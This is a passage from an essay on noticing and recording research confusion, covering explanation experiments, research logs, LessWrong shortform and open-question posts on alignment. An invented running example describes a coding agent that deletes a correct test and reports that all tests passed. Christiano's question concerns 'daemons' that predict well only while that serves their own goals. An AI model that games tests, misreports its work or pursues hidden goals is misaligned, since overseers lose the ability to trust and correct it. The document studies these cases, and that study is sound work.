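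But a lower second rating does not prove that the writer discovered anything. People tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a subjective question than the second, even when nothing has happened in between. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* with online workers in the United States and Canada. They first asked 240 people to rate how well they understood six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings fell for the explained device (d = 0.20), but they also fell for the five that participants had not been asked to explain (d = 0.37).

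Their next two experiments, with 327 and 264 participants, added a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The second experiment used the same six devices, and the third used two devices, two natural phenomena and two economic questions. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments, on the seven-point scale.

| What was rated | Before | After | Drop |
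|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: the device the person explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment: the other devices | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Second experiment: all devices, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Third experiment: the topic the person explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Third experiment: the other topics | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| Third experiment: all topics, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

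In the second experiment, copying a description of a bedroom produced about half the drop that explaining did. The difference between explaining a device and copying text was barely significant (p = .046), on a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction. In the third experiment, the drop for the explained topic was hardly larger than among the copiers. More people also seem to have quit the explanation groups than the copying groups. If those who quit were less reflective, the results from those who stayed would exaggerate the effect. Meyers and colleagues reply that the third experiment had more selective quitting but smaller effects.

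The ratings for unexplained topics are a bigger problem for the idea that writing exposes gaps. Someone who struggles to explain a speedometer and then lowers their rating of how well they understand snow has not found a gap in what they know about snow. The new rating may well be more accurate, since most people overestimate their understanding of most of these topics. But a researcher who feels less sure of everything still has nothing specific to write in a confusion statement.

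### Locating the gap

Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, also examined the explanations themselves. They recruited 74 undergraduates from an introductory psychology course at one American university and analysed the answers of 69. Each student rated twelve household devices, explained six of them, re-rating each immediately after explaining it, and then re-rated the other six. The average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40. The drop was again larger for the devices the students had not explained, perhaps partly because those devices always came last, after six attempts at explaining.

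Two assistants counted the causal links in each explanation, meaning the places where one part acts on another. Students whose explanations had fewer links lowered their ratings more, by about 0.08 of a point per link. Students who thought their explanation was incomplete also lowered their ratings more, but this is weaker evidence because they judged completeness after re-rating the device and may have expressed the same opinion twice. Neither measure predicted how much students lowered their ratings of devices they had not explained.

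The count of links suggests that when people try to explain something, they lose some confidence in general and also respond to what is missing from the explanation they have just written. The evidence for the second effect is only a correlation from one small sample of students, most of them men.

Neither experiment compared people's ratings with what they really knew. Research on reading does this more directly, by having people read several texts, judge how well they understood each one, and then take a test. According to *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension*, adults' judgements usually match their scores poorly, with a correlation of about 0.27. A correlation of 1 would mean that people ranked the texts in the order of their scores, and 0 that their ranking was no better than chance. When adults wrote a few keywords for each text some time after reading it, and then judged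 their understanding, the correlation rose to about 0.70. In sixth-graders it rose to about 0.40.

A general loss of confidence could not produce this improvement, because it would lower all the judgements without ranking them more accurately. The readers must have learned something about which texts they had understood. The delay also matters. A researcher could copy it by closing a paper and writing down its main points the next day.

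Explaining a text may help people judge how well they understand it more than listing keywords does. *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?* (Jacob, Lachner and Scheiter, 2021) describes a study by Fukaya in which students read five texts. Some students explained the contents, some wrote keywords, and others expected to explain but never did. The students who explained judged their comprehension more accurately than both other groups, with a large effect (d = 0.91).

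People can sometimes notice that they do not understand something without writing about it. In *Reflecting on explanatory ability*, Johnson, Murphy and Messer (2016) report nine experiments on the effect of thinking briefly about how well one could explain something step by step. This reduced people's overestimation of their understanding almost as much as a full explanation did and was 20 times faster, but it worked only for complex objects. In one experiment, the complex objects included a vacuum cleaner and the simple ones included reading glasses. Johnson and colleagues conclude that reflection works mainly by making people consider how complicated the object is. A minute's thought might therefore be enough to make a researcher doubt that they understand agency, but they would still have to find out which part of the idea they do not understand.

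These experiments measured how much people knew, or thought they knew, and none measured hidden assumptions. Assumptions may be harder to detect than missing knowledge. Someone who can't explain how pulling a zipper closes its teeth will probably notice when they reach that step, but an argument that rests on an unstated premise can seem complete to its author. Karnofsky's experience suggests that writers find such premises by arguing against a finished paragraph, but none of these experiments tested that.

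### Closing the gap

Finding a gap also does not necessarily fill it. Hausman and Kubik (2023), in *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, gave 210 people five passages to study. Some judged their understanding after a delay, with the text out of sight, but doing so did not improve their comprehension a week later, whether or not they had been told to recall the passages silently first. The judgements might still have helped them choose what to study again.

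Two large meta-analyses of classroom writing, each combining the results of many studies, also concern learning more than the detection of gaps. *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement* (Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson, 2004) combined results from 48 school programmes and found a small positive effect. The effect was larger in longer programmes and in those that used metacognitive prompts, which ask pupils to think about their own understanding or learning. It was smaller when the writing assignments were longer, so the amount of writing probably doesn't explain the benefit.

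*The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) included only studies with a comparison group and a test before the writing programme began. *Learning through writing* (2023), by the German research group Clearing House Unterricht, reviews its results. Across 56 studies with 6,235 pupils, writing about a subject improved learning by 0.30 of a standard deviation, which means that about 61% of the pupils who wrote did better than the average pupil in the comparison groups.

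The average effect was 0.40 with metacognitive prompts and 0.15 without them, and the latter was too small to distinguish from zero. This difference is in the same direction as in the earlier review, but Graham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the kinds of activity they compared, so it could be due to chance. They also don't report which prompts worked best. For example, the results don't separate the "muddiest point" exercise, in which students write down what was least clear in a lesson, from other prompts.

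Better studies tended to find smaller effects. Clearing House Unterricht lists an average of 0.21 for true experiments and 0.42 for quasi-experiments, in which researchers typically compare existing classes instead of assigning pupils at random. In the nine comparisons where more than a tenth of the pupils dropped out, the average was 0.05. The true benefit of classroom writing may therefore be nearer 0.2 than 0.3.

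Clearing House Unterricht describes a study relevant to rewriting, in which Hand, Hohenshell and Prain had 73 tenth-graders in four classes write a textbook article about biotechnology for younger students. Half of the classes then wrote a newspaper article that developed the same ideas, while the others copied from the board or filled in worksheets. The two groups did equally well on a test after the first article. After the second, the group that wrote it scored 0.70 standard deviations higher, and eight weeks later the difference was 1.09. However, the pupils received feedback on their drafts, so the second article also gave them another chance to learn what they had got wrong.

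Explaining can also help people discover things nobody has told them. Meyers and colleagues describe experiments by Williams and Lombrozo in which participants had to learn how items were sorted into categories. People who explained why an item might belong to a category were more likely to find the subtle rule behind the categories than people who carefully described the item. Research notes contain many careful descriptions, so this finding is a reason to add a sentence explaining why a case should count as an example of the concept.

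Noticing a gap in their understanding does not always make people easier to persuade. Humiston expected that it would, but participants who first tried to explain a policy changed their positions on it less than participants who had not explained anything. In an earlier study by Meyers and colleagues, people who had failed to explain something revised their views on economic questions more when they learned what professional economists thought than when they learned what the public thought. This happened even if they had been asked to explain how a helicopter takes off. The two results are compatible if people who notice their ignorance become more willing to trust experts but no more willing to accept an argument from anyone else. Neither study shows that participants went on to investigate the question themselves.

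### Explaining aloud

Students usually learn at least as much from explaining aloud as from explaining in writing. In one experiment that Jacob and colleagues review, students read about syllogisms and explained them to an imaginary fellow student. Those who spoke did better than students who reread the material (d = 0.43), but those who wrote did not do significantly better than the rereaders (d = 0.19). The difference between speaking and writing was not significant either. In another experiment, students read a Wikipedia article about combustion engines, and those who explained it aloud understood it better than those who explained it in writing (d = 0.67).

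In an earlier experiment by Jacob and colleagues, students who spoke learned more than students who wrote, but only when the text was difficult. The researchers suggest that speakers are more aware of an audience, even an imaginary one, and so mention more of the relevant concepts. The students who spoke also judged their own understanding more precisely, in what is the most direct comparison of the two methods for exposing gaps.

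Jacob and colleagues then tried to give writers the same awareness. They assigned 137 university students to explain a text about immunology aloud, in a text editor, or in a chat window with a picture of a fictitious student. A fourth group only recalled the material. The four groups learned equally well, so neither the chat window nor speaking aloud improved learning.

Evidence in the wider literature still favours speaking over writing. The review *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching* reports that explaining material aloud helps people learn it, but explaining it in writing does not. A real listener seems to help further. In studies collected in *Interactivity*, people who explained material to a partner face to face did better on later problems than people who explained it to themselves. For someone who is stuck, talking to a colleague may therefore be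 a better first step than writing a note.

These experiments tested a single explanation, though, and speech can't be reread unless somebody records it. Karnofsky listed the weaknesses of a paragraph he had in front of him, and Lavoisier had four earlier drafts to revise. A researcher could also combine speech and writing by explaining the problem to a colleague and then writing down the question neither of them could answer.

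There is less evidence about drawing. Graham and colleagues combined only eight comparisons that tested writing activities with graphical representations. The average effect was 0.19, and the uncertainty range included zero.

### When nobody knows the answer

Most participants in these experiments were students, schoolchildren or online workers. Someone already knew how the zipper or the combustion engine worked, so the experiments expose ignorance in the sense used earlier. A participant who fails to explain a zipper can read an expert's explanation and see which step was missing, but a researcher who fails to explain what makes a bacterium an agent has no such explanation to read.

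Expertise does not seem to protect people from the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Fisher and Keil in which people with undergraduate degrees overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. They also cite evidence that people overestimate their knowledge more when they think others in their community understand the topic. A newcomer to alignment research who assumes senior colleagues know exactly what "optimization" means could overestimate their own understanding of it for both reasons.

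There is less direct evidence about working scientists. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, a 2009 paper in the philosophy of science, starts from Keil's experiments with ordinary people and argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists share the illusion. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different, even though science works. Both papers argue from what is known about other people rather than testing researchers as they write about open problems.

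When no expert is available, researchers can use another kind of check. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends formal modelling and preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and plans before they collect data. Both require writing that can fail visibly, because data can contradict a recorded prediction and a model can't produce a result until its author has specified every part it needs. A formal model can still contain a bad assumption, as the five-and-ten agent does.

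## Keeping a confusion list or research log, in private or in public

A confusion statement, like a recorded prediction, does its author little good unless somebody goes back to it. Researchers keep these statements in a research log, which is ordered by date, or in a confusion list, which they rewrite as their ideas change. Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing logs with lists, or private records with public ones. The evidence comes from a few people's descriptions of their own notebooks and from records that anyone can read online.

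### What to write in an entry

In *The autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), an edition of the *Recollections of the development of my mind & character* that he wrote between 1876 and 1882, Darwin describes a "golden rule" he had followed for many years. Whenever he came across a published fact, an observation or a thought that went against his general results, he wrote it down at once, because he had found that he forgot these far more easily than favourable ones. He says that because of this habit, critics raised very few objections that he had not already noticed and tried to answer.

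Darwin recalled this late in life, and a scientist with a good theory might meet few surprising objections however he kept his notebooks. But his reason for writing at once also applies to confusion. A fact that doesn't fit is often the first sign that two beliefs conflict, and by the next day the writer may have explained it away.

A full entry gives the date, the confusion statement, what prompted it, the writer's current guess, what would settle the question, and its status. It is easy to leave out what prompted the confusion because it seems obvious on the day. Three weeks later, "unclear what the agent is aiming at" could refer to any of a dozen runs, and the writer can no longer check whether it described the original run fairly.

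A wrong guess often helps to answer a question, even though guessing can feel presumptuous to someone who is confused. In 1941 the physicist Richard Feynman, then a graduate student, read a short paper in which Paul Dirac called one mathematical expression the "analogue" of another. Feynman wondered why a physics paper would use that word, and whether it meant that the two were equal. He worked through the formulas at a blackboard and found that they were not. He then tried multiplying by a constant, and soon reached the Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics. The expressions were proportional, although the colleague beside him, Herbert Jehle, thought Dirac had meant only a loose comparison. Feynman could keep the word, the guess and the test in his head because he needed only one session at the blackboard, but a researcher whose question takes months has to write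 them down.

A good confusion statement ends with "what would settle it", a description of what an answer would look like. A writer who can't describe one should note that too. The status can be as simple as "open", "waiting for a result" or "split into two questions". Deciding when to mark a question "closed" is a separate problem.

The researcher whose coding agent deleted a test could keep her question in this form, adding a column at each revision and leaving the earlier ones unchanged. Her story, including the results here, is invented.

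| | 6 March | 13 March | 10 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The agent deleted a correct test. Did it misread the shop's rule, or was it trying to produce a clean report? | The agent can restate the rule and still deletes the test. Is it trying to produce a clean report? | Two explanations fit everything I have seen. What would make one of them right? |
| What prompted it | Tuesday's log. The agent deleted the test and reported that all tests passed. | I put the rule in the instructions and ran the task 20 times. It restated the rule correctly every time and deleted the test in 7 runs. | I ran the task 20 more times, with a report that counts a deleted test as a failure. It deleted nothing and repaired the program. |
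| Current guess | It misread the rule. | It is trying to produce a clean report. | Either that, or it is trying to do what I ask and took the new report as a request to leave tests alone. |
| What would settle it | Put the rule in the instructions, ask the agent to restate it, and repeat the task. | Make deletion spoil the report. If it still deletes the test, my guess is wrong. | A feature inside the agent that differs between the two, or an argument that there is no fact about which is right. |
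| Status | Open | Misreading ruled out, the rest open | Open. Ask a colleague, look again on 8 May. |

The researcher has narrowed her question, given up one guess and come to doubt another. The old columns also show that she may have ruled out a misreading too quickly on 13 March. She did so because the agent could restate the rule, but an agent might restate a rule and then fail to use it. If she had overwritten the March entries with April's, neither she nor her colleague could have found that assumption.

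### Standing lists and dated logs

Feynman kept a notebook for what he had not yet understood. In *The Feynman Notebook Method*, Newport, a writer on study and work habits, quotes the account by Feynman's biographer James Gleick. Before his oral examination at Princeton, Feynman went to MIT, where he could be alone, and started a notebook titled "Notebook Of Things I Don't Know About". For weeks he took each branch of physics apart and put it back together, looking for rough edges and inconsistencies. He was especially proud of the result.

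Several of Newport's readers asked what an entry in this notebook looked like, which Gleick doesn't say in his passage. One reader tried to show the others by writing down everything they could remember about digestion, including their doubts. They wrote that enzymes work in the stomach "(or is it in the intestines?)" and that food moves on to the next organ "(how?)". Each bracketed question is something to look up. This is a quick way to start a list, but the questions mostly come from ignorance, since any physiology textbook explains how food moves. Feynman's inconsistencies were closer to confusion, because two things he had learned could not both be right.

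Newport recommends keeping a separate notebook for each hard subject, because seeing the pages fill up keeps the learner motivated. Another reader pointed out that Gleick goes on to say Feynman's notebook was not much use for his examination. One examiner asked which colour is at the top of a rainbow, and Feynman nearly got it wrong. He did better when John Wheeler, his supervisor, read out a statement from a standard textbook that a hundred atoms shining out of step give fifty times the light of one, and asked him to derive it. Feynman replied that the textbook must be wrong, because by the same reasoning two atoms would shine no brighter than one.

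A notebook arranged by subject is a standing list that keeps related questions close together. *Questions about AI that bother me* (2022) is a public example, with 25 items under eight headings. One item, under "Deception", is about what makes an AI model switch to a goal its designer did not set. Another, under "Agent Foundations", is about where human agents get their goals. These questions might have been months apart in a log, but on one page a reader can see that both depend on what "goal" means, and that an answer to one might help with the other.

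The list's items are not individually dated, and few mention what prompted them. One reads, "Why was connectionism unlikely to succeed?" Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks, yet the item just above is about why deep neural networks have succeeded. A reader asked what the question meant. Another guessed that it was about why people had *thought* connectionism unlikely to succeed. The author confirmed this and added that the psychologist Steven Pinker's views were behind it. Four more words in the entry would have made this clear. Another item is better because it records both what happened and why it was surprising. In it, the author writes that students easily confused being an agent with being conscious, which was puzzling because the author had given them a very specific definition of agency.

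A log is better at preserving things that the writer doesn't yet know are important. The LessWrong user Algon recorded an example from topology, the study of shape and nearness without measurement, in which he was trying to reconstruct the definition of "paracompact". Every space in which one can define distances has this property. The definition depends on "refining" a collection of regions that covers the space, which means replacing it with regions that each fit inside one of the old ones. Algon thought of the right kind of refinement but immediately dismissed it as too weak, because of an analogy with a different use of "refined" in topology, and only later realized his mistake.

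Algon could have found the definition in any topology textbook, so he was not confused in the strict sense, but a researcher with no textbook can make the same error and may never find out. His remedy was to write down the concepts he comes up with and return to them when he gets stuck. If he rejects a concept, the entry has to include the reason, such as "too weak, by analogy with refined topologies", so that somebody can check it later. Algon then wondered whether a long list of ideas might serve as well as a transcript of his thoughts. It might, but only if he includes the ideas he has rejected, which people rarely bother to do.

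Daniel Tan, an alignment researcher, observes in *Notes* (2026), a selection of his short LessWrong posts, that people write thoughts down because they forget them, then lose track of the notes and build an index, which soon goes out of date. He has not found an indexing system that he likes and has kept to for long. He prefers to give each idea a "handle", a short, evocative phrase that brings the rest to mind and that he can also use with other people. The imaginary researcher might call her question "the clean-report problem". A handle has the risks of any suggestive term, and this one already favours one of her two explanations.

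The log and the confusion list work well together if the log comes first. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models and has supervised more than twenty papers, suggests in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) keeping a separate document of particularly interesting findings because it makes connections easier to spot. A researcher could do the same for confusions by writing everything in the log and copying any question that comes up twice to the list.

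### Reviewing the record

Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, also recommends a weekly review with seven questions. One is "What am I currently confused about?", and the next is whether the researcher is missing something. The others cover the current goal, progress towards it, where the time went, what got in the way, and which mistakes to avoid in future. He also advises briefly checking, ideally every day, whether the current task is still the most important one. Nanda presents the review as a way of deciding what to work on, so a confusion that isn't blocking anything can wait.

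He also warns that researchers get attached to one or two ideas, when they should usually give most of the probability to an explanation they have not thought of yet. A review is a good time to check the "current guess" line for this. The imaginary researcher has been moving between two explanations since March, and her next entry should allow for a third.

A writer who rereads the log each week can still remember what a hurried line meant. A standing list changes more slowly, so rereading it once a month is probably enough. It may help to write the confusion down again from memory before rereading the entry. In the reading experiments described earlier, adults judged their understanding much more accurately when they wrote keywords some time after reading the text. The writer can also compare the two versions of the confusion. If they differ, and nothing has happened in between to explain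 it, the writer is probably using a key word in a different sense.

Items may stay open for years in a field where researchers have to work out several concepts together, as Wentworth expects for agency and optimization. A list that only grows therefore doesn't prove that the research is failing. Rewriting items is a better sign of progress than closing them, and Wentworth's own questions became narrower between 2021 and 2025. If the list grows and its owner never rewrites anything, the likely causes are that the owner has stopped reading it or that the items are too vague for any result to affect them. To find out which, one can try to write what would settle each of the five oldest items, some of which will need only a search.

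People also stop updating their lists. *Questions about AI that bother me* was last updated on 30 January 2023, eight weeks after the first version, despite a promise to keep updating it. An old list can mislead readers if its author has since changed their mind, so there is good reason to print the date of the last revision at the top, as this list does.

### Why LessWrong created shortform

To publish a confusion list, a writer needs somewhere to put half-formed thoughts, and for a long time LessWrong had no official place for them. Some users made their own by creating a post named after themselves and adding notes to it as comments. In July 2019, after users had experimented with this for more than a year, the site's developers made it an official feature.

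Raemon (2019), in *Shortform Beta Launch*, the developer's announcement, gave several reasons for the change. Raemon had noticed that a Facebook post felt complete at three to five paragraphs, but that in LessWrong's editor, with its handsome type and blank white page, the same idea grew into a three-page essay and got worse. Raemon also wanted to share ideas before knowing whether they were any good, with people who had been following and could guess what Raemon meant. Writers sometimes don't know whether they are starting a short remark or a long essay, and Raemon wanted them to be able to press "submit" without deciding.

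A user's first shortform note now created that user's page automatically. Notes had previously stayed on the front page for a couple of hours at most. Now they had a page of their own, and each day's top five appeared in the site's daily list of posts. One reader objected that an open thread, a shared page for miscellaneous comments, already did all this. Raemon agreed that the mechanics were basically the same, but thought that authors feel more ownership of a page under their own name.

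The developers already knew that users wanted conflicting things. Some liked the obscurity because they could work out an early idea without immediate judgment. Others felt that nobody was reading their posts. A developer later wrote that shortform had not quite worked as hoped, because it was too buried to attract discussion from the people whose replies would have been most welcome. The aim had been to make users comfortable posting rough ideas anywhere on the site, but giving those ideas a special place also created a vague sense that they didn't belong elsewhere. The developer thought the EA Forum had done better by showing its version, quick takes, on the front page.

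### Two weeks of public notes

In January 2025 Tan stopped writing private notes and began posting LessWrong shortform comments every day instead. Each contained at least an interesting question or observation, which he often went on to explore. After about two weeks he called the experience "hugely positive". Other people could see what he was thinking and respond to it. He wrote more, so he could better see how his ideas were changing, and longer pieces became easier because he could build on existing notes. He could also see from votes what other people found interesting, a signal he described as noisy and biased but still useful.

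Two weeks is a short trial, and novelty may explain some of his enthusiasm. He planned to continue. His later selection contains seven notes from January 2025 and seven from the rest of that year. The daily habit may have faded, or he may just have liked the January notes best.

In another note, dated 27 March 2025 and about learning to ask for help, Tan writes that early in his career he would spend long hours alone with a difficult paper or an unfamiliar tool, when talking to its author or to someone who already used it would have been faster. He found it hardest to know when to ask, because "it's sometimes hard to tell when you are confused or stuck". Keeping a journal and logging his work a lot more helped him notice. He doesn't say that the log had to be public, and there is no obvious reason why it should be, since a person who has written the same question three days in a row can see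 that they are stuck even if nobody else reads the log.

### Six months of public confusion

Shoshannah Tekofsky started a public journal in December 2022, at the beginning of six months of alignment studies. She had received a research grant and wrote that she didn't know whether she was the right person for it, though admitting this felt like breaking a rule. In the first entry, *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies* (2022), she promised to show her work in progress, including her "unflattering confusions", rather than only her cleverest ideas, because she didn't trust anyone's self-assessment, including her own, and preferred to let people judge the work.

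Tekofsky's main worry was audience capture, in which a performer gradually turns into whatever the audience rewards. Her example is Nicholas Perry, a vegan who posted videos of his violin playing to almost no viewers. When he gave up veganism for his health, he invited people to watch his first meal. They cheered him on, he ate more, and the audience grew. By her account, he eventually stopped caring about veganism, the violin or his health. She didn't expect writing alignment articles to do that to her, but she thought new researchers could drift towards whatever brought approval without noticing. She tried to guard against this by publicly stating her principles in advance.

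She accepted that an unfiltered journal would contain more clutter. She said her intuition was that she had an 80% chance of ending up somewhere useless, but that three quarters of those times she would reach a dead end nobody had explored, which was worth recording so that others could avoid it. She also argued that people who write only afterwards remember selectively and tell a neater story, and that anyone who finds a journal too thin can stop reading it.

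Tekofsky kept the promise in the third entry, *Loose Threads on Intelligence* (2022). After three weeks of work on what intelligence is, she reported that she had no coherent answer and had found another question she would rather pursue. She suggested that readers skim. She compared deep learning to finding a path through the world, then commented that this might be "a tautological non-insight". Elsewhere she argued in four steps that a neural network could encode a person's utility function, the score they give to outcomes. She then wrote "MAGIC LEAP" before concluding that an aligned AI is one that has learned to map this function to observable states of the world.

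That label is useful in any research log because it marks a gap in the argument. It also drew attention to the right part of the post. A reader, Leon Lang, went through the entry almost line by line and wrote that he didn't know what mapping a utility function to world states meant. He offered a paraphrase, that an aligned AI steers towards states that the function in a person's brain would rate highly, and Tekofsky accepted it. Lang also doubted that anyone could measure such a function in a brain. The exchange made the conclusion clearer and raised a definite objection to it, though the leap remained. Readers don't always help this much. Two of the three comments on the first entry are about a picture that one reader found disturbing and Tekofsky agreed to remove.

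Tekofsky's index page, *Research Journals*, describes the series as weekly notes from a six-month journey. She roughly kept that pace at first, with three entries in just over three weeks, but the series has only seven entries, and a weekly journal would have had about 26. She had already mentioned a likely reason, which is that writing the journal took time away from research.

### What to publish and what to keep

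Feedback is the best argument for publishing. Lang's paraphrase and the exchange about connectionism both came from strangers who noticed an ambiguity the author had missed, which can't happen with a private notebook. Some people, such as Tan, also write more when they expect readers, though Tekofsky's pledge did not keep her journal going every week.

The scores are a poor guide to which confusions are worth pursuing. *Loose Threads on Intelligence* drew Lang's long reply but has the lowest score of Tekofsky's seven entries, 11. The highest, 53, went to a review of OpenAI's approach to alignment. Scores in Tan's selection vary similarly. In December 2024 he wrote that he was "pretty confused" about why describing language models in human terms had become so much more common, and asked whether the old arguments against it had stopped applying. That note has 6 points, while a worked-out argument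 about knowledge that models do not put into words has 84 and a list of programming tips has 46.

Readers do not always punish doubt, however. In another note, Tan calls his own view "rather uninformed" and ends with an open question about how to regulate the computing power that models use after training. That note has 45 points. Topic and timing probably matter more than how confused the author sounds. LessWrong lets readers vote on whether they agree with a comment, separately from their overall vote. The developer who was disappointed in shortform thought this helped a little, but that people still tend to vote strongly for whatever their group favours. A note expressing confusion about one of the group's favourite concepts may therefore score badly because it raises a good question.

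A researcher who used scores to choose her next question would drift in the way Tekofsky feared. There is little sign that Tekofsky did this. After the review that scored 53, she published a typology of alignment problems and some notes on her research process rather than another review, which would have been the obvious way to repeat the success. Only two entries followed, so this is weak evidence. A simple precaution is to write down which questions seem most important before looking at the votes.

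The harm to reputation is harder to judge. Tan and Tekofsky report none from their public notes, but people whose notes did hurt them may have deleted the notes or never written about what happened. The risk is probably greatest for newcomers whose readers include possible employers and funders. Tekofsky wanted the right people to work on alignment, without knowing whether she was one of them, and argued that an open record lets others evaluate work in progress. This is a good argument from the field's point of view, but it is less reassuring to someone who might lose a grant because of their notes.

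Clutter burdens the reader more than the writer. Tekofsky is right that people can skip a journal, but they have to read some of it before they can decide to, and Soares doubted that half-confused thoughts would help a wide audience. A writer can reduce the burden by publishing the current version of an entry and keeping the earlier columns private. Colleagues who want the history can ask for it.

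A research group can keep its log in a Slack or Discord channel, a middle option between a private notebook and a public page. The few readers know the project, and nobody scores the entries. For most researchers this is probably the best place for the daily log, including rejected ideas and bad guesses. If a question is still unanswered after a few weekly reviews, and the group can't answer it either, it is a good candidate for an open-question post.

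## Writing a public post about a question you cannot answer

A confusion statement that works in a group's own channel needs more context before a stranger on LessWrong can help. A public post has to explain why the question matters and what the group has tried, which colleagues on the project already know.

### What a stranger needs

In November 2020 Wentworth published a short account, based on a conversation with Ruby of the LessWrong team, of what an open problem does for its readers. A good write-up defines the problem so clearly that anyone who understands the explanation could recognize a solution. It explains why an answer would be valuable and why it is hard to find. It offers starting points, usually existing techniques and the reasons they fall short. It also gives people a reason to try the problem, because once many people know that it is hard and important, they will respect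 whoever solves it.

Wentworth thinks the definition is especially hard in a field without settled concepts. He imagines fifty researchers judging whether a proposal solves a problem about agents that are part of their own environment. They would probably disagree. An author who could write a definition that led them to agree would have little confusion left, so a confused author can't be expected to supply one.

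Such an author can still say which kinds of answer would help. The context and starting points are easier to provide, because a decent research log already contains what prompted the question and which guesses failed. The reward comes last, and the author has little control over it. Wentworth adds that the reward can go to the wrong problems, since a problem that is easy to explain reaches more people than a valuable one that is hard to explain.

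The imaginary researcher whose coding agent deleted a test might post this:

> **What would make it true that a coding agent "wanted" a clean report?**
>
> I told a coding agent to get a shop's program working. In 7 of 20 runs it deleted a correct test and reported that all tests passed, although it could restate the rule that the test checks. When I changed the report to count a deleted test as a failure, it deleted nothing in 20 runs and repaired the program. Perhaps the agent aims at a clean report, or perhaps it tries to do what I ask and took the new report as a request to leave tests alone. I care which is true because it might affect how the agent behaves on jobs that produce no report. I would welcome an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, a feature inside the agent that would distinguish them, an argument that there is no fact of the matter, or a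 better question. I don't have a definition of "aim" that I trust. The instructions and logs are attached.

Most of this comes from her log. She had to add the reason she cares and the admission about "aim". Readers can see from that admission that they may criticize the word as well as the explanations.

### Katja Grace's doubts about fragile values

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, opened a 2019 post by saying it was about her own confusions. She asked readers to point her to earlier work, or to correct her in a few sentences if the matter was already settled.

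She wrote about an argument for why alignment is hard. According to the argument, human values are too complex for anyone to write down fully, and so fragile that a small error in the description would make almost any future that fits it worthless. In the usual examples, leaving out boredom leads to an endlessly repetitive universe, and leaving out consciousness leads to a universe with nobody in it to enjoy anything.

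Grace was not convinced. Leaving consciousness out of a description of value seemed to her like forgetting to say that faces have nostrils. People make such mistakes when they describe a face by hand, but machine learning systems trained on examples produce something much more like a face. She also thought that the argument assumed an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gained influence gradually, the outcome would depend on whether people could correct them faster than their influence grew, and she had seen little analysis of that.

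The reply with the most votes came from Wentworth, who objected that the "distance" between a description and what is truly good has no settled meaning. Two descriptions can be close in human terms and far apart in the terms an AI system uses, and nobody knows which measure of distance matters. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning seems very good at learning such measures. They argued at length about whether a system that understands images well would have the same concept of a tree as a human. They eventually found that Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth only cared about what somebody could verify in advance. Shah was a little frustrated, because he had known about that disagreement before they started.

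About a year later, Alex Turner reviewed the post and its comments. He was glad the discussion had taken place in public but thought it had not meaningfully clarified the risk from AI, because people were defending and attacking different claims. Even if two people agree about distance, one who expects a single powerful system to maximize a fixed description of value will call value fragile, while one who expects many weaker systems, with people correcting them along the way, will say it isn't. Turner proposed asking separately which errors a given kind of system can tolerate, which kinds of system tolerate a given error, and which systems people are likely to build.

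Wentworth read the first part of the review and thought it should make the distance measure explicit. Then he reached a quotation from his own comment and found he had made the same point a year earlier. The two of them then restated the problem mathematically. Let u be the true value of a state of the world and u′ a slightly wrong version of u. When does the state that scores best on u′ also score nearly as well as possible on u?

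Wentworth sketched a toy model. Near the best state, w*, one can approximate u by a quadratic:

u(w) ≈ u(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply value falls in each direction. Suppose it has an eigenvalue of −0.01 in one direction and −100 in another. Moving one unit in the first direction lowers value by 0.005, and moving one unit in the second lowers it by 50. A mistaken u′ does little harm if the circumstances allow only changes in the first direction, but value is fragile if they allow changes in the second. Wentworth said the model had a very long list of problems, and Turner had not decided whether there were good theorems to find.

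Grace's post led to a more precise question, though it did not settle whether value is fragile. Anyone trying to answer the new question first has to specify two quantities, the error and the constraints. Reaching this question took more than a year, and most of the progress came after a reader reviewed the whole discussion and worked out why people disagreed. Authors can do this themselves by returning to an old thread and listing what each commenter took the question to mean.

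### Paul Christiano's question about minimal circuits

Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018) is narrower and begins with a warning that it is weird and very informal. Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, imagines searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and using it to make new predictions. The search might find a "daemon", an algorithm with its own goals that predicts well because doing so currently serves them. In new conditions, it might stop predicting well and give whatever predictions serve its goals instead.

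Christiano was fairly convinced that this could happen in a search for the simplest algorithm, because a very short program with unlimited computing time can contain a powerful planner. He suspected that it could not happen in a search only for the most efficient algorithm. To make the question precise, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem can be a daemon.

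His intuition was that it can't. A daemon has to work out whether predicting well is in its interest. As long as it is, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict well.

Christiano said which results he would find useful. Someone might prove that minimal circuits are never daemons, or show that they can be, which he thought would be even more interesting. Someone might also state the worry about daemons precisely enough to show that it does not apply to minimal circuits. He also listed the obstacles, the most serious being "understanding what we are talking about". He did not expect full clarity about "daemon" or "optimization" before starting, and thought better concepts would come from working on the problem. He conceded that the question had little importance in itself, because realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, but he chose it because people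 have unusually strong intuitions about it.

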